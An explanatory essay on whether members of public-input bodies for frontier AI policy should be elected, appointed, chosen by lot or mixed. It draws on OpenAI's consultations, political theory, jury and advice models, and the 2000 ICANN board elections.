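# Elected, appointed or mixed: who should sit on public-input bodies for frontier AI policy

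## What is a public-input body on frontier AI, and how can its members be chosen?

A public-input body brings the views or judgement of people outside government and the AI companies into policy, usually by giving advice. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change from year to year. Governments, the United Nations and AI companies are setting up such bodies, and researchers and campaigners are proposing others. They disagree about who should sit on these bodies and who should choose the members.

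An early proposal came from Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its chief executive, who told the New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI planned to let "wide swaths of the world" vote for the members of a new governance board. He explained that if he were not involved, he would want to know why the people involved got to decide what happened to him (quoted in full in Marcus, *Sam Altman, then and now*). Tad Friend's profile containing the remark ran in the issue of 10 October (SFist, 2016), titled "Adding a Zero" in print and "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" online (Lashinsky, 2016).

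By 2023 the plan no longer included voters. Altman told an ABC interviewer that representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions might write a governing document for AI developers to follow. The New Atlantis presented this exchange alongside the 2016 remark. The same year, OpenAI started a grant programme for democratic methods of setting rules for AI. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose ten to receive $100,000 each. When OpenAI announced a new safety committee in May 2024, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the company, asked what had happened to the "wide swaths of the world" in the 2016 remark.

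None of these steps put a seat to a public vote, and the complaint persists. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) objected that nobody had elected Altman to decide how much harm people should accept in return for the technology's benefits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wrote that "we must make deliberate choices" about the world to build. Altman had asked roughly who "we" are ten years earlier.

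### Advising and deciding

Most public-input bodies advise, whereas the governance board Altman first described sounds like one that would make decisions. An advisory body can have much less power. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably differ, and each participant ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained the ranking. Participants did not comment on the Model Spec itself. A separate AI model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Researchers and an automated process turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others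 and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

OpenAI therefore did the drafting at every stage after the ranking. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it said that changes to the highest-ranking rules in the document were less likely to be adopted. OpenAI listed legitimacy among the exercise's limitations, but its stated concern was only that people would find a partly automated process hard to interpret.

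OpenAI also has a body with decision-making power, its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Delaware's attorney general secured this commitment, which is quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. But the committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and takes no public input, while the company's public-input efforts have no decision-making power. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, proposes combining public input and power gradually. The public would define values and priorities, experts would work out the technical means, and a "People's Constitutional AI Council" might later move from input towards oversight. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace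 Of Frontier AI*, would have a citizens' assembly take up the speed of AI development.

A body that can stop an AI release needs a stronger justification for who chose its members than one that only gives advice, because bad advice is easier to ignore than a bad decision.

### Four routes to a seat

Members can be elected by voters, appointed by an official, a minister, an organisation or a selection committee, or chosen at random, which is called selection by lot or sortition. Organisers usually adjust the random draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex, education and region. The best-known body chosen by lot is the citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. A mixed body either uses more than one of these methods or combines experts, politicians and lay members (people who are not specialists in the subject).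 Some bodies also reserve stakeholder seats for groups with an interest in the outcome, such as industry or trade unions.

Labelling a body "elected", "appointed" or "mixed" leaves out who nominates candidates, who makes the final choice, who can remove members, and how long they serve. Any of these can matter more than the label. For example, a committee that chooses the three candidates in an election may largely decide the result before anyone votes. Members also have much more reason to please whoever can reappoint them if they serve one-year renewable terms than if they serve a single long term.

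OpenAI's boards help illustrate these questions, though they are governing boards and not public-input bodies. A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) gives the board of the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, the sole power to appoint the for-profit company's directors, and the power to remove them, for as long as the nonprofit holds a particular class of shares. However, the two boards had nearly the same members, so the Foundation's directors mostly held this power over themselves. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight people on the Foundation's board after the restructuring of October 2025, and all but one also sat on the company's board. (OpenAI said that a second director would leave the company's board within a year.) The Foundation has also announced two further directors, the chief executives of the digital bank Nubank and the financial company BNY, who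 both joined both boards.

Selection by lot has a similar problem, because somebody has to compile the list from which members are drawn, set the quotas and replace people who decline. Several teams in OpenAI's grant programme had trouble with the first of these tasks. Some found that the participants they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism was associated with more support for how AI models behave. Most had serious trouble reaching people with poor internet access. The 2025 consultation admitted only people who could read English, and about a third of the participants lived in the United States. None of these exercises was a lottery over a whole population, but a lottery that drew from an online panel would produce a body with the same bias.

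### Who votes

"Elected" is the most misleading label, because what it means in practice depends on who can vote. Altman's phrase about wide swaths of the world suggests the general public, but does not specify which parts of the world would take part, how voters would be registered or how much weight each country would have. A company could more easily let its users vote, because it already has their accounts. That would exclude people who never use the product but may lose work to it or suffer from its misuse, and people with several accounts could vote more than once unless the company found a way to check.

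Specialists also elect their peers, and existing members of scientific academies commonly vote in new ones. Winning such a vote is evidence that people who know the field respect the candidate's work. But it gives the candidate no mandate from anyone outside the field, and the elections may reproduce blind spots that the profession shares. In many international bodies, states vote for the members. A very small country's government may have the same vote as a very large one's, and citizens can influence the result only through a government they may have had no part in choosing. Members chosen in any of these four ways can truthfully be called "elected".

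### Quality of advice

Good advice is accurate, complete, independent and usable. It is accurate if its facts and forecasts are correct, including, for example, whether a safeguard works as its developer claims. It is complete if it leaves out no important consideration or affected group. It is independent if the members reached their conclusions on the merits. The opposite of independence is capture, in which an interest that the body should judge independently controls its conclusions. Advice is usable if its recipient can act on it in time and within their powers.

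These qualities can conflict. The people who know most about an unreleased model work for the company that built it, so a body that includes them may gain accuracy but lose independence. Accuracy also does not apply to every question a body may have to answer. No fact could make a participant's preference about, for example, sexual content in chatbot replies correct, and the 80% agreement in OpenAI's consultation measures how much people liked what the document already prescribed, not how good the document is. Questions of value need a different test, perhaps whether members heard the opposing case and whether they would still hold their view a week later. The second condition is not easily met, since many of the grant teams found that public opinion on AI changed often, sometimes from day to day.

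An essay in The New Atlantis argues more generally that people cannot deliberate well about a problem they have not yet seen. It imagines a summit in 1712 at which Thomas Newcomen, whose steam engine had just drained its first mine, meets three monarchs and a representative sample of serfs and peasants to settle the future of his machine. They could hardly have foreseen the industrial revolution. This is a strong argument against expecting a public body to forecast, but it applies to the monarchs and the engineer as well as the peasants. It therefore gives no reason to prefer one composition over another unless some members foresee better than others.

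### Legitimacy and where it comes from

Legitimacy can mean the right to be heeded (the normative sense) or the public's belief in that right (the perceived sense). *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the perceived sense, drawn from the sociologist Max Weber and the political theorist David Beetham. A body can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. If its members win a fraudulent election and nobody detects the fraud, the public believes in a right they don't have. Members chosen by a fair lottery may have the right but lack public belief in it if nobody has heard of the lottery.

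Political scientists commonly trace legitimacy to three sources. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in government, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process in between, particularly its openness, competence and accountability. She argues that good results can make up for limited participation and vice versa, but that a well-run process cannot make up for a lack of either. In her account, a corrupt or biased process can still undermine both.

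Abiri is less willing to accept results as a substitute for participation. He argues that social media companies gave far more people the means to speak and still faced a crisis of legitimacy, because the public asked why a handful of firms should set the terms. He agrees with Schmidt on process. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions on content, can make those decisions less arbitrary, but he thinks it cannot justify Meta's power to make them.

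The evidence that participation itself raises trust is harder to interpret than its advocates suggest. Rose cites a rise in Taiwanese citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 and credits new digital consultation tools, along with changes in values and communication. But in those years the governing party also changed and the government's response to the pandemic was widely praised, so what the government delivered may explain much of the rise. Two of OpenAI's grant teams found that people who took part in a session on AI policy became more likely to think the public capable of guiding AI. That finding covers only participants, and almost everyone affected by a body's advice will not have taken part.

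### Authorisation, accountability and resemblance

Input legitimacy needs one more division, because "who takes part" runs together several claims that a member might make. In 1967 the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four views of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists as formalistic, descriptive, symbolic and substantive. The formalistic view has two parts. Authorisation is the act that gives a representative standing to speak for others, and it comes before the representative does anything. Accountability comes afterwards: the people represented can demand an explanation and punish a bad performance, usually by removal. Descriptive representation is resemblance, the degree to which members share the traits of the population. (Symbolic representation concerns what a member stands for in people's minds, and substantive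 representation concerns whether the member in fact serves their interests, which no method of selection can guarantee.)

| Route | Authorisation | Accountability | Descriptive representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election by the public | Direct, from those who could vote | To voters, if members can stand again | Usually weak; candidates need time, money or fame |
| Election by users | From customers only | To customers, if the company respects the result | Resembles the user base at best |
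| Election by specialists | From the profession | To colleagues | Weak |
| Election by states | From governments | To governments | By country, rarely by class or education |
| Appointment | From the appointer, who may answer to voters | To whoever can remove or reappoint | Whatever the appointer aims for |
| Selection by lot | From whoever set up the lottery | Little; members go home afterwards | Strong, if the list is good and enough people accept |
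| Mixture | Differs from member to member | Differs from member to member | Depends on the share of seats |

Elections are reputed to provide both formal elements of representation, prior authorisation and later accountability. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* points out that representatives who claim a constituency without an election are constrained by neither. A fair number of people who speak for "the public" on AI are in this position. Even for elected members, though, accountability depends on conditions that a new body may not meet. A member who serves a single term does not face voters again, and voters cannot punish a member for work on a company's unreleased systems if that work must stay secret.

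Nobody can have all of these at full strength, and an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that people hold representatives to mutually incompatible standards. A mixed body may sometimes solve this problem, but the claims belong to particular members and do not automatically pass to the body. If twelve people chosen by lot sit with twelve appointed experts and the experts write the report, the report may gain little from the lottery beyond a resemblance to the public.

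## Why might the way members are chosen change their advice?

The way members are chosen can change what a body recommends, apart from any question of their right to sit on it. Theorists have described several ways this could happen, each based on assumptions that may not hold for a body advising on AI. Some apply even when every member is honest and wants only the right answer, while others arise because members want a particular result or want to keep their seats.

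### Pooling honest judgements

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 concerns a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer and that a group settles by majority vote. Condorcet assumed that every member has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that members' errors are independent, so that one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. For an odd number of members n, the probability that the majority is right is:

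P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of members who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. If three members are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 such members, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101, about 98%. If members are more often wrong than right, adding members makes the majority less accurate. When each member is right 45% of the time, the majority is right about 37% of the time with 11 members and about 16% with 101.

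A larger group can make up for less expertise, but it may need many more people. It takes 17 independent members with 60% accuracy, deciding by majority vote, to match one expert with 80%. Adding weaker members to a strong one can also lower accuracy. If two people with 60% accuracy join the expert and all three votes count equally, the majority is right only 74% of the time, although two people with 70% accuracy would raise the figure to 83%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes this trade-off as a notorious issue in committee design. It also warns that any stand-in for competence, such as a university degree, may mislead. For a new question about frontier AI, nobody knows in advance how accurate each member will be.

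Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Members who never speak to each other may still have read the same report or trained in the same methods, and a misleading report would mislead them all. Suppose that the 101 members follow one source that is right 60% of the time on half of all questions, and judge independently on the other half. The group's accuracy falls from 98% to about 79% (the average of 60% and 98%), and adding members could not raise it above 80%. A more general theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry likewise implies that, as a group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that the evidence is neutral.

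Experts whom one official appoints from a few laboratories may share most of their sources. Members of a citizens' assembly may start with much more varied sources, but the organisers can undo that variety by giving everyone the same briefing. When members exchange sources in discussion, each knows more afterwards, but they also become more alike.

### Diversity against ability

A more ambitious claim is that a varied group can beat a group of the best individuals. Hong and Page (2004) tested this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, using a computer simulation in which solvers searched for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a ring. Each solver was an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. A solver with the list 12, 4, 13 looks 12 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries 4 places ahead,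 then 13, and stops when none of the three steps finds a higher value. A team of ten solvers picked at random from the 6,840 possible ones beat a team of the ten with the best individual records.

*The Logic of Diversity* explains the result by describing solvers who take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. Solvers with similar lists tend to get stuck in the same places, so a second one adds little to the first. When the mathematician Abigail Thompson reran the simulation, her ten best solvers had similar lists. They used only ten of the twenty step lengths between them, and three of the ten lists consisted of the numbers 6, 10 and 17 in different orders. The one random team whose lists she printed used nineteen, though ten random lists would cover about sixteen on average.

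Hélène Landemore, who wants a citizens' assembly to consider the speed of AI development, built on this result in her 2013 book *Democratic Reason*. She argued that nobody can know beforehand which outlook a political problem will call for, so the safest way to get variety is to include many people, or to draw members by lot when the group must be small. However, according to the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, diversity in the simulation meant differences in how people represent and approach a problem, not necessarily differences in race, gender, age or experience. A lottery balanced by age, sex and region provides this kind of variety only if people who differ in those traits also think differently about the question.

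In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), Thompson criticized both the simulation and a theorem that Hong and Page published with it. The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes fails, that some solver can improve on any answer short of the best, and that one solver is better than all the others. Thompson found a counterexample to the theorem as stated. She also argued that the repaired version is nearly trivial, because it compares a group containing every kind of solver, which always succeeds under the assumptions, with many copies of the best solver, which sometimes fails. With six kinds of solver, the proof would compare 50 random picks with the best 50 out of 10,000, who would all be identical, unlike real job applicants or committee members.

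Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but credited it to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search. She built teams with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. In 2019 the philosopher Daniel Singer replied that diversity does explain the result. The measure gives him some support because it treats two lists as completely different if no number appears in the same position in both. The lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 get the top score even though they contain the same steps. A team could therefore score perfectly and still cover few step lengths, so Thompson's test may be stronger evidence against the measure than against diversity.

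The models give little support to either side. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated them and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. Landemore's premise, that nobody knows in advance whose outlook will help, remains plausible without the theorem. Experiments with people are needed to show how much it favours lay members over a well-chosen set of experts from different fields.

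### Advisers with a stake in the result

So far we have assumed that every member reports honestly. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what happens when an adviser knows more than the decision-maker and wants a somewhat different result. In a standard numerical version, adapted here to AI policy, the right level of access to a new AI model lies somewhere between 0 (no access) and 1 (unrestricted access). The adviser knows the right level, but the government considers every level equally likely. The adviser wants 0.1 more than the right level, and the government knows this.

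If the government believed exact figures, the adviser would add 0.1. The government would then learn to subtract 0.1, the adviser would add more, and exact figures would stop being informative. But the government can still trust a rough statement. Suppose the adviser reports only whether the right level is below or above 0.3. The government responds with the midpoint of the range, which is 0.15 after "below" and 0.65 after "above". An adviser who knows that the right level is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints. If the right level is below 0.3, the adviser prefers 0.15, and if it is above 0.3, the adviser prefers 0.65, so the adviser has no reason to lie.

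The government's average squared error falls from 0.083 with no advice to 0.031, compared with zero under full honesty. An adviser with a bias of 0.25 or more can convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that communication always takes this form of coarse ranges and that, under some further assumptions, it becomes more informative as the parties' preferences get closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected part of the proof but confirmed the theorem on which it rests. An adviser who simply fears AI more than the government does faces the same problem, even without dishonesty about facts or a financial conflict of interest.

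Whether a second adviser helps depends on which way each adviser leans. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) presents a model in which two experts have the same perfect information and speak publicly in turn. If both lean in the same direction, the decision-maker gains nothing by adding the more biased expert to the less biased one. If they lean in opposite directions, consulting both helps unless both are extremists, in which case they reveal nothing. The gain also disappears if an extremist speaks last. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a chance for rebuttal can bring out the full truth when the experts lean in opposite directions.

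These results imply that giving a stakeholder seat to a second company representative with a larger stake would add nothing if both knew the same facts. In practice the second may know something the first does not, so a second industry seat could still be useful. But the results weaken the case for pairing a committed advocate of fast release with an equally committed opponent in the hope that their disagreement will reveal the truth.

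Unlike the other models, the one in Beniers and Swank's *On the Composition of Committees* (2003) accounts for the effort members must make to find information. In their model, a decision-maker keeps the status quo unless somebody finds a good reason for a project. One piece of evidence for the project and one against it each exist with probability one half. Two members can each make the effort to look for one piece. They are not paid for finding it and care only about the decision. The evidence is "hard", meaning that members can hide it but cannot forge it.

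A member who looks for evidence against the project changes the decision only if there is evidence on both sides, because without supporting evidence the project would fail anyway. That happens one time in four, so the member must dislike the project by at least four times the effort of looking. Suppose each piece of evidence is worth 1 and the decision-maker starts out opposed to the project by 0.4. If the effort of looking is 0.05, two members who share the decision-maker's view will find all the evidence. If it is 0.2, neither will look. The decision-maker then needs an opponent who dislikes the project by at least 0.8 and a second member who starts out less than 0.2 against it.

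Beniers and Swank concluded that a decision-maker should appoint like-minded members when information is easy to gather and members with opposed views when gathering it takes a lot of effort. The recommendation changes for "soft" information that nobody else can verify, such as an overall impression of how reckless a developer is. Members with strong views would distort it, so the decision-maker can learn it only from people with similar preferences. A single panel may need to read thousands of pages of safety tests, which is closer to gathering hard evidence, and also judge a company's culture, which relies more on soft information.

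Later models support the case for members with opposed views, but only under some conditions. Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, found that a more polarised committee gathers more information under a given voting rule. The best committee in that model decides unanimously. One moderately biased member has the decisive vote, and the others, who strongly oppose that member, supply the information. In the model in *Committee preferences and information acquisition*, a polarised committee can outperform a neutral one when one member's research makes another's less necessary, but not when each member's research makes the other's more valuable. Checking whether a safeguard works may be an example of the second case if a test result means little until somebody else has studied how attackers behave.

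### Members who want to be re-elected

Unlike appointment for a fixed term, elections let voters remove members who do not share their aims and give members who want to stay a reason to serve the voters. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), weighed these benefits against pandering, which means choosing an option because it is popular when another would be better. They compared decisions made by public vote, by a "politician" who must stand for re-election, and by a "judge" who need not. Their "judge" can be any appointed official whose decisions do not affect how long they serve.

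The model covers two decisions with an election in between. Suppose the more popular option is right 60% of the time. Officials know which option is right, but only 70% of them share the public's aims, and the rest want the opposite. If the public decides both questions directly, it makes 1.2 right decisions on average, compared with 1.4 for a judge who follows their own preference.

If politicians care more about achieving something than staying in office, they also follow their own preference, and voters re-elect only those who chose the popular option. The expected number of right decisions is then 1.44. The gain over the judge is small because voters sometimes dismiss a good politician who was right to be unpopular. If politicians care more about staying in office, they all pick the popular option before the election, so voters learn nothing about whom to remove and the total falls to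 1.3. Maskin and Tirole therefore found that electing such politicians is never the best arrangement when voters cannot learn the results in time. Either a judge or a direct vote does better, depending on how well informed the public is.

If voters are likely to find out before the election whether a decision was right, even a politician who mainly wants to stay in office has reason to choose well. Politicians tend to have less reason to do so on technical questions, because working out the right answer takes effort and pandering requires only a poll. Maskin and Tirole would therefore leave highly technical decisions to judges, along with decisions that carry a large risk that a majority will mistreat a minority. They cite lower household electricity prices in American states that elect their regulators as related evidence that elected officials behave differently.

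In *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, Maskin and Tirole studied officials who spend money on particular groups to win votes. This spending can widen the government's deficit, but facing voters may also make an official more careful with money if voters can see the deficit and do not know how inclined the official is to spend. How much the public can observe may therefore matter as much as whether it elects the members.

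Appointed members with renewable terms can pander too, because they may want to be reappointed. Maskin and Tirole also describe a model by Stephen Morris in which an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision-maker still hides information, because the truth would make the adviser look prejudiced. A scientist might likewise understate a risk to avoid seeming alarmist.

Members chosen by lot do not need to win another term, and if the draw is large and fair, most of them will probably share the majority's aims. They differ from the judge in the model only because the judge is assumed to know the right answer, which is a large difference when the question is technical.

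### Whether to release a risky model

Suppose a company has built an AI model that might help amateurs attack computer networks. Its safeguards passed the company's tests, but outside testers disagree about whether the safeguards will hold. A government asks a public-input body whether to allow release now or require a six-month delay. Polls favour delay, which is the right choice in 60% of cases like this. The accuracies below are illustrative and follow from the jury formula.

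| Body | How members reach their view | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 11 members elected by the public and seeking re-election | All follow the polls | 60% |
| 11 appointed experts, each right 70% of the time | Independently | 92% |
| The same 11 experts | All share one outlook, so they are right or wrong together | 70% |
| 101 members chosen by lot, each right 60% of the time | Independently | 98% |
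| The same 101 members | All follow one source, itself right 60% of the time, on half the questions | 79% |
| 101 members chosen by lot, each right 45% of the time after a misleading briefing | Otherwise independently | 16% |

The ranges overlap too much to tell from the selection method which body would advise best. Pandering is especially damaging in a group because it removes the benefit of having several members: if eleven people all copy the same poll, they are no more accurate than the poll.

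If members elected by the public recommend releasing a model and an attack follows, voters will probably hear about it before the next election, but if they recommend delaying a safe model, nobody sees the benefits the public missed. Their advice is therefore likely to lean towards caution even when the public is evenly split. Members elected by the company's users might lean towards release if those users are impatient for the product. Members elected by fellow specialists would have more reason to worry about their standing in the profession than about what the public or users think.

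In the models, appointed members' advice depends on who appointed them and how hard the evidence is to find. Experts who share the government's outlook would probably give it a frank overall judgement, but they may not read the raw test records if that takes weeks and the company has supplied a convenient summary. Two experts with opposing views would probably look harder for evidence, but their overall judgements would be less trustworthy. A mixed body could have two such experts testify and rebut each other, and then have members chosen by lot vote. Those members would have more than one source, provided neither expert dominates the discussion.

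Researchers can test several of these predictions without waiting for a real release. To test for pandering, they could give the same evidence to elected members who can stand again and to elected members in their final term, and vary the poll results each group sees. They could place a known flaw in a file of safety tests and compare how often like-minded and opposed pairs of members find it. To test the effect of shared sources, they could give parts of an assembly different briefings and compare secret votes before and after discussion. They could also draw questions with known answers from past cases in which a safeguard has since clearly held or failed.

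The recommendation itself is much harder to score because, if the government delays the release, nobody observes what an immediate release would have done. A body can partly address this by also making narrower forecasts, such as whether outside testers will defeat the safeguard within 30 days of a controlled trial. But the recommendation also depends on how much risk is worth accepting for the model's benefits, a judgement that even a perfect forecasting record would not test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, jury theorems apply to such a judgement only if it can be correct or incorrect independently of the vote, and critics of Landemore's earlier work doubt that political judgements can be.

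## What has happened where members were elected?

Few bodies that govern a technology have let the public elect their members. One that did is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the nonprofit that coordinates internet names and addresses. In October 2000, internet users around the world elected five of its 19 directors online. In 2016, Sam Altman wanted much of the world to vote for a governance board. In a July 2024 Washington Post article, he named ICANN as one possible model for international AI governance, though it had not held another public vote for its directors since 2000.

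Few of the ICANN board's decisions are purely technical. Creating a new domain ending also affects trademarks and competition between companies, as the NGO and Academic ICANN Study's *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001) pointed out. This was one of the main arguments for giving ordinary users a vote.

### How ICANN ran the election

When the US government began handing these functions to ICANN in 1998, the plan reserved nine board seats for technical and commercial organisations, nine for individual users (called "at-large" members) and one for ICANN's president. Appointed directors filled the users' seats at first. ICANN then planned to have users elect an 18-member council, which would choose the nine at-large directors.

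Berman, Harshbarger and colleagues (2000) found in *ICANN's Global Elections* that almost everyone they consulted was sceptical of this plan. Few potential voters had heard of ICANN, and the election could go ahead with only 5,000 registered members out of millions of eligible people, so an organised group might easily win it. Berman and colleagues recommended direct election, and thought ICANN should hold a good election even if it missed its September 2000 deadline. In March 2000, after campaign groups objected to the council at a meeting in Cairo, the board agreed to direct election for only five seats, and appointed directors kept the other four.

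Each of five regions elected one director from a ballot of up to seven candidates. A committee appointed by the board nominated some candidates. Others could get on the ballot if at least 2% of the region's active members endorsed them, with a minimum of 20 endorsements. An early draft set the requirement at 10%, which critics thought nobody would reach.

ICANN's nominating committee chose its candidates first, so each one left one fewer place on the ballot for candidates put forward by members. The committee filled two places in Africa and five in Europe without explaining the difference. In North America it filled four, leaving three. Slashdot's *ICANN Endorsements; Cyber-Federalist 28* (2000) shows that the top three contenders for those places had 473, 351 and 324 endorsements in early September, while the fourth had 96. ICANN kept members' addresses private, so candidates could not write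 to the voters. They relied on web pages, an official question-and-answer forum and events that others organised, including a debate at Harvard.

Anyone with an email address and a postal address could register as a member for free. ICANN then mailed each applicant a PIN, which they had to enter on a website to activate their membership. This letter was the main safeguard against people registering twice, but it was weak because members of a household were allowed to share an address, so one person with several email accounts could pose as a family.

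Voting lasted ten days, and voters could rank as many candidates as they liked. If nobody had more than half of the first choices, a computer eliminated the candidate with the fewest votes and passed those votes to each voter's next choice, repeating this until somebody had a majority. In four regions a candidate won a majority on the first count, so voters' lower choices were used only in North America.

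### From 158,000 registrations to 34,035 votes

The Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections around the world, monitored this one. About 158,000 people registered, 76,183 activated their membership and 34,035 voted, according to the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats*. Only about a fifth of the people who registered therefore went on to vote. (Registration totals vary because some include invalid and duplicate records.)

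Some people lost interest, but ICANN's arrangements also kept people out. Its staff had expected at most 20,000 registrations and had built servers for about 100 a day. On the busiest day 24,310 got through, and nobody knows how many people gave up. ICANN addressed every letter in the Latin alphabet, and many of those it sent to China came back. In Africa, many internet users had email but no practical access to the web, so they could neither register nor vote. ICANN's *At Large Membership and Elections* (2000) still called registration a "tremendous success", and registrations did exceed the staff's forecast.

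| Region | Active members (approximate) | Votes | Turnout of active members | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 320 | 130 | 41% | Nii Quaynor, 52% |
| Asia-Pacific | 38,400 | 17,745 | 46% | Masanobu Katoh, 79% |
| Europe | 23,500 | 11,309 | 48% | Andy Mueller-Maguhn, 52% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3,600 | 1,402 | 39% | Ivan Moura Campos, 67% |
| North America | 10,700 | 3,449 | 32% | Karl Auerbach, after transfers |

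Each region elected one ICANN director, so a vote in Africa counted for about 136 times as much as a vote in Asia-Pacific. Quaynor won the African seat with 67 votes, and Katoh won the Asia-Pacific seat with about 14,000. The committee that designed the election had accepted this kind of inequality because it feared that candidates from Africa and Latin America would lose on a single worldwide ballot. That fear was reasonable, since Asia-Pacific alone cast 52% of all votes. The committee assumed that a later worldwide election for the other four seats would restore the balance, but ICANN never held one.

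There were also large imbalances within regions. After heavy media coverage, Germany had more registrations than the rest of Europe combined. Japan had 38,931 registrations and China 33,670, while many poorer Asian countries had very few. The Carter Center reported evidence from a Japanese campaign group that a company and some government agencies had sought registrations and votes for a Japanese candidate. Whether this amounted to capture depends partly on local custom. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study reported that Japanese employers and trade unions had until recently told their employees and members how to vote in national elections, and that people in Japan did not consider this unfair unless it broke a specific rule. ICANN had hardly any rules on campaigning and no means of enforcing them.

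The electorate also differed from internet users in gender and occupation. Women made up about 13% of active members in North America, the highest share in any region, and about a third of the members there worked in technical fields. A worldwide vote open to anyone may therefore produce an electorate much like the profession it is supposed to check.

### The outsiders who won

Auerbach, an engineer at the network equipment company Cisco, was one of ICANN's harshest critics. He told the Los Angeles Times that part of his platform was to get rid of the senior staff (*Stirring the 'Dot-Whatever' Pot*). Barbara Simons, whom observers also regarded as a reformer, came second. Europe elected Mueller-Maguhn, a spokesman for the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club.

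Both winners had reached the ballot through members' endorsements. If the board's committee had nominated every candidate, voters in these two regions could not have chosen either of them. The 2% rule may therefore have affected the board's membership as much as the decision to hold an election did.

Auerbach's later lawsuit against ICANN gives some idea of what an elected outsider can do. Management wanted him to accept conditions before he inspected the company's records. He sued in 2002, and a California court ruled in his favour. A director who owed the seat to management would probably have been less willing to sue. But this is one case about scrutiny of the organisation, so it doesn't show whether elected directors made better decisions about domain names.

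### Disagreement over whether it worked

The Carter Center called the election largely open, competitive and transparent, and said the winners took their seats without controversy. It also found that the registration system made it almost impossible to assess the integrity of the voters' list or the secrecy of the vote. The report's author had sat on the committee that designed the election, and acknowledged that this part of the work was not independent observation.

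The NGO and Academic ICANN Study, a collaboration of ten research teams, called the election a "qualified success" and the five winners competent. It found no evidence that companies had captured the North American seat. This is only mildly reassuring because, according to the study, ICANN had not collected or released the data needed to estimate fraud or determine whether organised groups had captured directors. The study still recommended direct election for at least as many directors as the technical and commercial organisations chose. Three members of its team, Alan Levin, Jeanette Hofmann and Raúl Echeberría, had stood in 2000 and lost, so they were hardly neutral, though they were not defending their own wins.

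In the study's North American interviews, people who had supported reform candidates tended to praise the election, while those who had opposed the idea from the start, or disliked the winner, tended to find structural flaws. Most people in both groups still accepted the result. That is an achievement for a new institution, but the interviewees already followed ICANN closely, so their acceptance doesn't show that the wider public, which had not heard of the result, saw it as legitimate.

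*The feasibility of global democracy* (Klein, 2001) gave the most direct defence of the ICANN elections. Klein argued that they cast doubt on the strongest versions of the claim that democracy cannot work on a global scale, and concluded that democracy at ICANN had worked well enough to justify funding improvements. That conclusion can hold even if the 34,035 voters were unrepresentative, as long as ICANN could fix what went wrong. Many of the failures were fixable: larger servers, more time and letters in local alphabets would all have helped. The 2000 election cost about $350,000, or roughly $10 per vote, so there was room to spend more.

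Palfrey (2004), in *The End of the Experiment*, reviewed the election and more than 100,000 public comments and reached a much gloomier conclusion than Klein. He found that the board had based its decisions largely on the recommendations of its professional staff and of organisations representing technical and commercial interests, and that users had little way of knowing how to take part effectively. Klein and Palfrey can both be right, because an election can work tolerably well as an election and still change little, particularly when the winners hold five of 19 seats and the staff prepare the papers.

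### Why direct election ended and what replaced it

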